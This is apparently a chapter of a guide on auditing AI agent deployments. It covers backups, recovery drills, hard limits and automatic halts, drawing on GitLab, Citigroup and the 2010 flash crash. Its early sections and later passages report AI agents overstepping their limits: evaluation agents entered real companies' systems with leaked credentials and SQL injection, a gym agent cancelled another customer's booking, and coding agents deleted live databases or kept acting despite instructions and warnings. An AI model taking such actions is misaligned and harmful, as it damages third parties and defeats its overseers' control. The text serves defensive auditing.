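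Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models used "basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints". An unauthenticated endpoint is an address where a service answers requests without checking who sent them. At one company that happened to share its name with a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

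In another evaluation, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. The application's debug page, which shows developers a program's internal settings, was open to the internet and displayed credentials. The model also used SQL injection, entering database commands where an application expects ordinary text. This works only if the application passes the text to its database without proper checks.

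The remaining organization in Anthropic's July report was a security company. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. Because the scanner's job was to run suspicious software, the vendor should not have kept credentials for a live system where that software could read them.

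OpenAI's agents did the most damage at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploads, each of which allowed a dataset to run code on the company's servers. The agents then gathered credentials from those servers and used them to move into several internal clusters, which are groups of linked servers. Raftari adds that they used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials as well. According to Axios, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

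In its wider review, OpenAI found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent had accessed its systems too (Fortune, 2026). Service providers may have trouble noticing this kind of entry because a sign-in with a valid credential can look like the customer's own.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. A firm that knows of no intrusions may therefore still have openings. The Record points out that the loss of production data creates legal risks for both Anthropic and the organization whose systems were entered.

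Most of these details come from the AI developers, which chose what to publish and withheld most of the organizations' names, so outsiders can't check whether a password was really weak. Hugging Face's account is stronger evidence on this point, because the company had little reason to exaggerate its own faults. The agents succeeded in every case, so the cases show which weaknesses let agents in but not how many firms have them.

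### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

A firm that secures its own software can still be exposed through software it buys. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software from other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and workplace chat messages on Slack. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes the original Washington Post report.

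Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputed how serious it was. It said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, also reports Anthropic's reply that the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of the AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not fully following the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look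 for flaws. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

Both companies have a stake in their own account. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's invitation. He said that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that connected third-party applications are a difficult problem for everyone.

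An auditor needs only the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic's most valuable assets stayed out of reach, which suggests that it had separated them from its business systems. But many firms have nothing more sensitive than salaries, contracts and internal messages, and for them the same entry would be a serious breach. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed their repairs. To do that quickly, a firm needs a list of every outside application connected to its systems, with details of what each can read and how to disconnect it.

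### Tests by other people's agents

None of these organizations had deployed the agent that entered it. The agent's owner does not have to be a security researcher, either. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, relay an Australian news report about a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation.

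The gym had a hidden weakness, and a customer's agent triggered it during a routine errand. So even a firm that has decided against agents, or postponed them, needs the outward-facing part of this audit. The table lists checks based on the cases. The firm should run them only on its own systems, with test accounts.

| Weakness | Where an agent used it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable password | An organization that Gemini entered | Try common passwords and variants of the firm's name, and require a second proof of identity |
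| Credentials in public code | Two organizations that Gemini entered | Scan the firm's public repositories and those of its staff and contractors, including old versions |
| Public debug page | A company that Anthropic's research model entered | Request every public address without signing in and read what comes back |
| Credentials beside untrusted files | A security vendor and Hugging Face | List the credentials on each machine that opens files from strangers |
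| No check of who owns a record | The gym | Sign in as one test customer and try to cancel another's booking |
| Flaws in bought software | Anthropic | List the connected applications and practice disconnecting one |

### Whether agents find openings sooner or more cheaply

Human attackers have long found weak passwords and forgotten keys and used simple programs to scan thousands of addresses, so it is fair to object that agents add little. The cases partly support this objection. Anthropic writes that its models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities in its three July incidents, and a competent intruder could probably have entered the same organizations.

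None of the cases shows that agents are faster or cheaper than people, because none compares the hours and costs of each on the same targets. Cathedral's 12 hours have no human time to compare with, and they apparently exclude several days in which, according to Anthropic, Cathedral tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's evaluation runs each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which is not quick for guessing a weak password, though much of that time went on other things.

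Hugging Face writes that agents lower the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign". The company had just analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events, so its opinion is informed, but it gives no cost figures. According to Lu and Bengio, roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, so it may not have been cheap. Anthropic (2026) writes that finding vulnerabilities is "easier than ever", but it wrote this when launching a security program built on its own models.

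There is a plausible economic reason to expect more attempts on small firms. An attempt pays an attacker if

chance of success × value of what is there > cost of trying

Suppose an attempt to steal data worth $2,000 has a 1% chance of success, which makes the attempt worth $20 on average. An attacker would not pay $100 for a skilled person's time to make that attempt, but would pay $5 for an agent to make it. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how far real costs have fallen in these cases.

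The objection is weakest where no attacker is involved. The man on the waiting list had not asked for a way to cancel other people's bookings, and the analyst in the earlier example was not looking for salaries. People like them seldom found such openings because they had neither the skill nor a reason to look. When software searches on their behalf, the number of searchers grows even if criminals get no faster. The evidence is one news report and the way workplace search works, which supports an increase but doesn't show how large it is.

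A firm should close the openings in the table whether people or agents are more likely to find them. The speed of agents mainly affects how often the firm should repeat the search and how fast it should make repairs, though hurried patching can cause outages. The firm can gather some evidence of how quickly openings are found by planting decoy credentials, which give no access but send an alert when somebody tries them. If decoys in public code went untouched for a month last year and now draw an attempt within a day, a yearly search is no longer enough, whether the attempts come from people or agents.

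## Testing whether damage can be undone

An audit never fixes every weakness, and an agent needs some powerful access to do useful work. So the auditor also has to find out which of the agent's mistakes the firm could undo, what undoing them would cost, and whether the backups the firm counts on exist.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

For each action the agent can take, the auditor can suppose that it has just happened by mistake and ask what the firm would do next. The answer determines which of three classes the action belongs to.

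| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The firm can put everything back exactly as it was | An edit to a private document with a version history |
| Reversible at a cost | A known further step leads to an acceptable result, at a cost the firm can estimate | An order that the supplier will cancel for a fee; a deleted table that a working backup contains |
| Irreversible | No step undoes the effect | An email to a customer; deletion of the only copy |

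*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale of five classes and sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write it back without help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first condition. A firm can delete a published message, for example, but readers may still remember it.

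A command's name is a poor guide to whether its damage can be undone. In July 2026, a developer's agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command first empties a scratch database named in one of its options, and the agent entered the live database there. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, relays the developer's report that this reset all 22 tables of a personal website. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

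Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three.

Irreversible actions seem rare in daily use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because an AI model judged each call in isolation. At that rate, agents that take 20,000 actions a day would take about 160 irreversible ones.

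Irreversible actions make up a much larger share of what agents can do. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and classed 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels with an AI model's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. A firm should therefore write down how it would undo each action and test that procedure, instead of copying a label from a list.

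Managers often start from likelihood and reason that an agent would hardly ever delete the customer database. Reversibility deserves more weight, because the firm can test it in advance, while the likelihood of a mistake changes with the task, the model and the files the agent happens to read. An invented comparison shows how little a better estimate of likelihood may change:

- A wrong label on a support ticket happens once in 100 actions and costs $5 to correct, or $0.05 per action.
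- A deletion of the only copy of a database happens once in 50,000 actions and costs $2 million, or $40 per action.

Suppose the firm has guessed ten times too low for the label and ten times too high for the deletion. The corrected costs are $0.50 for the label and $4 for the deletion, so the deletion is still the more expensive risk.

Severity matters as well as reversibility. A misspelled thank-you note can't be unsent, but it is harmless. A payroll system that goes offline on payday does harm even if someone restores it the next morning. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity.

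Resetting an agent does not undo its changes to the firm's systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which a developer can only partly reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is even rarer. The firm will usually have to provide its own means of recovery.

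### Two recovery measures

The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data a firm is prepared to lose, measured as the time since the last usable backup. The recovery time objective is how quickly the data must be back in use. A firm can meet one and badly miss the other. In April 2022, Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, deleted 883 of its customers' sites by mistake. It reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days to get their sites back (Atlassian, 2022).

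Suppose an online shop backs up its database at 2:00 every night and takes 150 orders an hour (all figures in this example are invented). At 17:00 an agent wipes the database. The shop loses

17:00 − 2:00 = 15 hours of data, or 15 × 150 = 2,250 orders

Just before the next backup, the loss would have been 24 hours, or 3,600 orders. The time to restore is a sum:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | 20 |
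| Finding the right backup and the person who can use it | 40 |
| Copying 900 GB at 100 MB per second | 150 |
| Checking the result | 90 |
| Total | 300 |

If the shop can tolerate losing one hour of data and being closed for four hours, it misses both objectives. Hourly backups would meet the first but wouldn't shorten the closure. Disks twice as fast would cut recovery time by 75 minutes, to 3 hours and 45 minutes, which is within the four-hour limit.

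The calculation changes if nobody notices the damage for days. Railway, the hosting company from the PocketOS case, lets customers schedule daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. If an agent began corrupting records 10 days ago, every daily backup contains some of the damage, and the newest clean copy is a weekly one between 10 and 17 days old. If the corruption began more than 89 days ago, no clean copy is left.

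Restoring an old copy also removes the good work that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the whole file from a copy taken before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit every time. Merging the two versions preserved the later edit when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. A plan for recovering from slow damage therefore needs a way to repair selected records as well as restore everything.

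### GitLab's database loss in 2017

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects for developers, was trying to repair a standby copy of the main database. The repair required emptying the standby server's data folder, but the engineer emptied the main server's instead. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

The company had several methods of recovery. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the state of each one that night.

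| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database | The storage was empty, because the export program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error |
| Disk snapshots | GitLab had turned them on for other servers but not for the database |
| Standby server | Engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair |
| Snapshots for filling the test system | They worked, and the newest was about six hours old |

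The failed exports had produced warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had happened to take it by hand that afternoon to test something else. The latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old.

Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. At the reported speed of around 60 megabits per second, that is enough time to copy roughly 490 GB. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

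The case is a useful baseline because no AI was involved. The engineer acted on the wrong target, as agents did in many of the reported incidents, and an agent that emptied the same folder would have left the company with the same recovery options. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Its account is strong evidence about its own backups, since it published details that embarrassed it, but it doesn't show how many other firms have backups in the same condition.

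GitLab focused on recovery rather than on blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safer delete command would prevent only one kind of mistake, while a good restore also helps after a disk failure or any other data loss. The same argument applies to data that agents delete or damage, but not to the emails they send or the payments they make, which a backup can't reverse.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

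DataTalks.Club runs free online courses. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. The fullest account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the owner, alexeyondata.

The owner was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has built in a state file, and its `destroy` command removes everything on that list. The agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping the two projects apart. The owner combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then came about in five steps:

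1. The owner had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of existing systems and began building duplicates.
2. The owner noticed the long list of new systems, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, the owner copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The owner didn't notice.
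5. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This sounded reasonable to the owner, who let it run.

The command removed the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic backups, because the request to Amazon covered them. The owner could see a record that a backup had run at 2:00 that morning but could not open it.

Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that the owner could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Until then, the owner faced the possibility that the data was gone for good. A firm should not plan on such a recovery, because it depends on a copy that the customer cannot control or test.

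Before that night, the owner would probably have classed deleting the database as reversible with some loss, because it was backed up daily. But the same command could delete both the database and its backups, so the backups offered no protection against it.

The account is credible because the owner takes the blame and describes the agent's good advice as well as its mistake. It is still one person's memory of a stressful night. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and ran Codex CLI and Claude Code three times each. Neither agent repeated the deletion, but three runs each are too few to rule it out.

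The owner has since stored backups outside Terraform, turned on deletion protection, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The owner acknowledges that a command can switch off deletion protection. An agent with enough access could do that and then delete the database.

### Originals deleted after an empty copy

Moving a file by copying it and then deleting the original is safe only if the copy contains the data. In the Cowork incident, the copy contained only iCloud's empty placeholders.

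Wang and colleagues also ran their replication 30 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and the files disappeared in 28 runs. Codex CLI and Claude Code lost the files in every run but never in the matched controls. They failed because the user's own check gave them no reason to stop. The check used a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change, and the placeholder had the right one.

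The file count can also be correct, since each placeholder counts as one file. A better check is to open some of the copies or compare their sizes with what the firm expects. A check for one kind of placeholder can also go out of date. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023) reports that Apple's computers used to leave a stub in the original folder when a file was moved online, but that Apple has changed how they handle these files.

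The safest order is to copy, open the copies, and delete the originals only after a waiting period.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, builds that waiting period into the system. A request to delete hides the data or marks it for removal, and the system destroys it only later. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how this works for a storage volume deleted through Railway's dashboard:

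1. The system checks that the user is an administrator and, if the user has set up a second proof of identity, asks for it.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
3. It emails the administrators so that they can object.
4. It waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, the system restores the volume.
5. If none arrives, it destroys the volume permanently.

If the process fails before the end, the system removes the mark and reports the error, so the volume survives. But the published code deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details. Refusing an incomplete request would be safer.

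The delay has to cover every path to the data, including the dashboard, the API, the command line, infrastructure tools such as Terraform, and the firm's own maintenance scripts. PocketOS lost its volume through an API that skipped the delay. According to TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022), Atlassian's staff ran a script in the wrong mode. The script could either mark data for deletion or remove it permanently, as the law sometimes requires. Atlassian then promised soft deletion across all its systems. By November 2022, it had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything, which leaves fewer paths to cover.

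Commands run inside the database are easy to overlook. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer asks for help after a single database command erased a business's booking, customer and financial records. The reply on the forum was that Railway's safeguards apply to deleting a volume, and that this volume was intact. The delay on deleting volumes therefore did not protect the data inside this one. The customer does not say whether a person or an agent ran the command.

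An auditor can test whether deletions can be undone by creating a worthless item, deleting it by each route the agent could use, and trying to restore it each time. The agent's credentials should not allow it to empty the trash or shorten the delay before a deletion becomes permanent. Somebody also has to notice the deletion before that delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts at 18:00 on Friday ends at 18:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

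The firm also needs a way to undo overwriting. If an agent replaces every customer's address with the wrong one, a tool that only recovers deleted records won't help, so the firm needs earlier versions of the records.

Delayed deletion can't help with sent messages, published data or payments that have gone through. The recipient of a payment may return it, but the firm can't count on that. For these actions, a delay helps only if it comes before the action takes effect, for example when a mail system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it.

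### The recovery drill

A drill tests whether the firm can restore what it has classed as recoverable. The firm should run the drill before giving the agent access, and the order of the steps matters.

1. **Restore to a separate place.** A restore over the live system could destroy good data if the backup turns out to be bad. The separate copy must not be able to act on the outside world either. GitLab removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, from its test copies so that they would not go off by accident.
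2. **Check contents as well as file counts.** Open a random sample of files, look for a record that somebody created shortly before the backup, and compare a total that the firm knows from elsewhere, such as last month's sales. If 1% of the files are damaged, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).
3. **Time it.** Start the clock when someone reports the loss and stop it when staff can work again. Compare the result with the recovery time objective, and compare the age of the newest good record with the recovery point objective.
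4. **Confirm that the agent's credentials cannot reach the backups.** Sign in as the agent and try to read a backup, delete a worthless one made for the purpose, and change how long the system keeps them. All three attempts should fail. Include any credential the agent could find, as well as the one it normally uses.

If the last step fails, the firm can keep a copy in a separate account that the agent cannot access, or use immutable backups, which nobody can change or delete before a set date. An agent's ability to read backups matters as much as its ability to delete them, because a backup contains everything in the live system and often has weaker protection.

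The owner of DataTalks.Club now runs part of this drill every night. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This check would have exposed GitLab's empty storage within a day. The new database is then kept as a spare until the next night, switched off so that the owner pays only for storage.

### How a drill can mislead

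The most serious risk is that a drill tests a smaller loss than the real one. Atlassian had practiced restoring single sites and had tested its backups, but it had no way to restore hundreds of sites together. Its first method took about 70 steps and required creating a new site for each deleted one. If each restoration took one hour (an invented figure), restoring 883 sites one after another would take about 37 days. An agent can delete many things in one session, so at least one drill should test recovery from the largest loss its access allows.

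Weak checks also produce false confidence. A table in which every grade was wrong would still pass a row count like the nightly one at DataTalks.Club. GitLab's restored database looked complete, but the webhooks were missing and staff had to recover them separately.

Drills often take place under unusually good conditions, when the expert is at work, the passwords are at hand and everyone knows which backup to use. At Atlassian, the deletion also removed some of the customers' contact details, so the company could not easily reach the customers it had cut off, and they could not file support requests in the normal way. In a more realistic drill, someone who didn't write the recovery instructions follows them without using any system that the loss would have taken down.

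An undo command that works in one situation may fail in another. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard way to undo a change that an agent has saved in git. In the ordinary case, the command restored everything they measured. When the agent's change completed a merge of two versions, the command lost the record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had saved another change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place.

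A successful drill shows only that recovery worked that day. GitLab's exports failed because the database and the export program were different versions, a mismatch that an upgrade can introduce. The firm should repeat the drill after each change to the database, the backup software or the agent's access. It should also occasionally make a backup fail on purpose to check that someone receives the warning.

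## Setting limits, approvals and automatic stops

Backups can't undo a sent email or a payment, and restoring a large database may take days. For actions like these, a firm needs controls that prevent damage or stop it while it is still small. The five common kinds of control differ in what happens when the agent disregards them and when no one is watching.

| Control | How it works | If the agent disregards it | If nobody is watching |
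|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | States in advance what the agent must not do | The action goes ahead | It depends on the agent |
| Warning | Describes a danger just before the action | The action goes ahead | It depends on the agent |
| Human approval | Holds the action until a person agrees | The action waits, if a system outside the agent enforces the wait | The action waits |
| Hard limit | Refuses actions above a set amount | The system still refuses | The system still refuses |
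| Automatic halt | Stops all further actions once a measurement passes a threshold | The system still stops them | The system still stops them |

### Instructions and warnings

Instructions are the easiest control to add, but agents often break them. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the case of the agents with missing keys and tested a version whose prompt forbade messaging other workers. In that version, 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted on the shared message board.

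They also tested instructions and warnings in other replications. For each of five models, they chose the 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm most often, changed one thing, and ran them again.

| Change | Runs that ended in harm, across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note after each tool output that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
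| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note was a warning that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note of the same length barely helped, so the improvement came from the warning's content rather than the interruption. All these percentages come from replications that the models had already failed, so they are much higher than the harm rates for the whole set. With 40 runs, the true rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still be as high as about 13%.

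A firm can warn an agent only about hazards it knows of, and it can usually fix those instead. For example, if tests use the live database, separating the two is better than warning the agent. Warnings are most useful while a fix is pending, or for a tool that is dangerous by design, such as one that deletes customer accounts. Naming the safe method in the task instructions is also worthwhile, since it takes only one sentence.

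Some models act despite a warning. Wang and colleagues replayed the harmful step of 208 runs. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 runs and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, no change they tried halved the harm, including a warning immediately before the step. They recommend giving the warning at the moment of action, but their results support giving it earlier as well. In 19 runs only an early warning halved the harm, in 6 only a late one did, and in 53 either was enough.

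### Sizing a hard limit

A hard limit needs a number, and many firms pick a round one. They can calculate it from the loss they are prepared to accept. Rearranging the earlier formula for the cost of an incident gives

time allowed = tolerable loss ÷ (rate of action × damage per action)

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows how short this time can be. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, counting holdings and short sales together. If the positions grew evenly, they grew by

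$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second

At this rate, the account holding them passed its unenforced $2 million limit after

$2 million ÷ $2.46 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds

No person could have noticed the breach and disconnected the router in that time. The actual trades probably came less evenly, but even if they had started ten times more slowly, a person would have had only eight seconds. A clearer screen or a more alert supervisor could have shortened the incident but not enforced the limit.

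The $2 million figure limited the size of the position, but a firm usually cares more about how much it could lose. Knight lost over $460 million on positions totaling $6.65 billion, or about 7 cents per dollar. If it had been willing to lose $5 million (an invented figure), the same ratio would give a position limit of about $72 million, which it would have reached after 29 seconds. The ratio is only a guide, because a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

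The limit has to be lower than $72 million, because stopping takes time and orders already on their way may still go through. The SEC found that the position limits of Knight's trading groups did not take outstanding orders into account. A limit that does is

limit = largest tolerable position − growth per second × seconds needed to stop

If an automatic stop takes five seconds, the limit is 72 − 2.46 × 5, or about $60 million. If a person needs two minutes to stop the actor, the result is 72 − 2.46 × 120, or about −$223 million. A negative result means no limit can keep the loss within $5 million. The firm then has to stop the actor faster, slow it down or accept a larger loss.

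The same calculation works for an agent that pays refunds. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the firm can tolerate $2,000 of wrong refunds, or 50 at an average of $40 each, and that the agent can pay 10 a minute. If the stop takes a minute to work, the agent can pay 10 more refunds in that time, so the limit is 50 − 10 = 40.

A limit also needs a period, which should be the time it would take somebody to notice wrong refunds. If staff check refunds every evening, the agent may pay 40 a day. That is far too low for a shop that normally pays 200 a day, but the shop could check five times a day and allow 40 refunds between checks. Or it could count only refunds that don't match a returned parcel, so that most correct refunds don't count toward the limit.

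All agents that can cause the same loss should share one limit. Ten agents with a limit of 40 refunds each could pay out 400, worth $16,000.

### Citigroup's trading error in 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. No AI was involved, but the case shows how warnings, approvals, limits and halts performed against the same mistake.

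Two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) follow the order through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Value of the shares |
|---|---|
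| The trader enters the order | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects some of the rest | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend more orders during trading | $163 billion |
| The firm sells shares before the trader cancels the order | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks, which traders could not override, stopped more than half of the basket by value. But they applied to each company's shares separately, and the main one allowed up to $2 billion. The basket's 349 orders totaled $444 billion, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most passed. The London desk had no hard limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was $4 billion at the time of the order. The same limit in London would have canceled the whole basket.

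The soft blocks were warnings that the trader could override. A single window listed 711 messages, 65 of them hard blocks, but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could only override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The PRA concluded that traders could click through such windows "with ease".

The trader did check the order, using a field that normally showed its total value. That morning a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price of $7,684.40. The field therefore showed −58 million, which was the number the trader expected. Because of the same missing data, the warning about the basket's total value, at the bottom of the list, showed only that the system could not find the value.

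A final confirmation window did show the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Human monitors did not stop the sale either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email about the incident arrived 20 minutes after the sale had ended. The trader noticed an unexpected position, discovered the error and canceled the order about 14 minutes after placing it, but Citigroup still lost $48 million.

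One automatic control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed a trading limit 985 times in about a year without the approval that the firm's policy required. A firm should therefore give each temporary change to a limit an end date, and no agent should be able to change its own limits.

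The notices are strong evidence of what happened, because they contain detailed records and Citigroup settled with both regulators. It is also safe to say that a limit on the total would have stopped the order, which was 111 times New York's $4 billion limit. But that limit is still 69 times the intended sale, so it would have let through a smaller but serious error. After the incident, Citigroup adopted the $4 billion limit in London, cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%.

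### Automatic halts and the 2010 flash crash

An automatic halt can stop harm that builds up from many permitted actions, which a limit on each action can't, because the halt responds to the state of the whole system. A well-known example comes from May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

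The 2010 program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using both manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

Volume was a poor basis for a limit because it rose as the market got worse. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014) calculated in *The Flash Crash* that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier that day, so 9% of volume was also nearly eight times as many contracts.

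An agent's limit can have the same fault. Suppose an agent is allowed to make at most 5% of all changes to a database, and other programs respond to each of its changes with several of their own. Each change the agent makes then adds to the total, which raises the number of changes it is allowed. Limiting the agent to a fixed number of changes per hour avoids this.

At 2:45:28 p.m., after the E-Mini's price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The selling program kept going until about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising, so the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return. But this is a single case without a control, and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

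Other automatic pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had systems that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible on its own, but when many firms stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. The exchanges later canceled over 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by 60% or more from those just before.

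Before a firm sets up an automatic stop for its agents, it should find out what depends on their work. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in neither system, and stopping every agent that answers urgent requests may do more harm than stopping just one. For financial markets, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short trading pauses followed by an agreed procedure for reopening. A firm can similarly decide in advance who may restart an agent and what they must check first.

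#### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff traced the crash to the large sale and the way other automated traders responded to it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could react. In a survey a month after the crash, though, over 80% of advisers to small investors named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributor.

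The exchange objected to the focus on the mutual fund company. It pointed out that the sale was a legitimate hedge, made up less than 9% of the volume while it ran, and began after the market's mood was already clear. The last point is well supported, since the E-Mini had lost more than half of its early-morning buying interest by 2:30 p.m.

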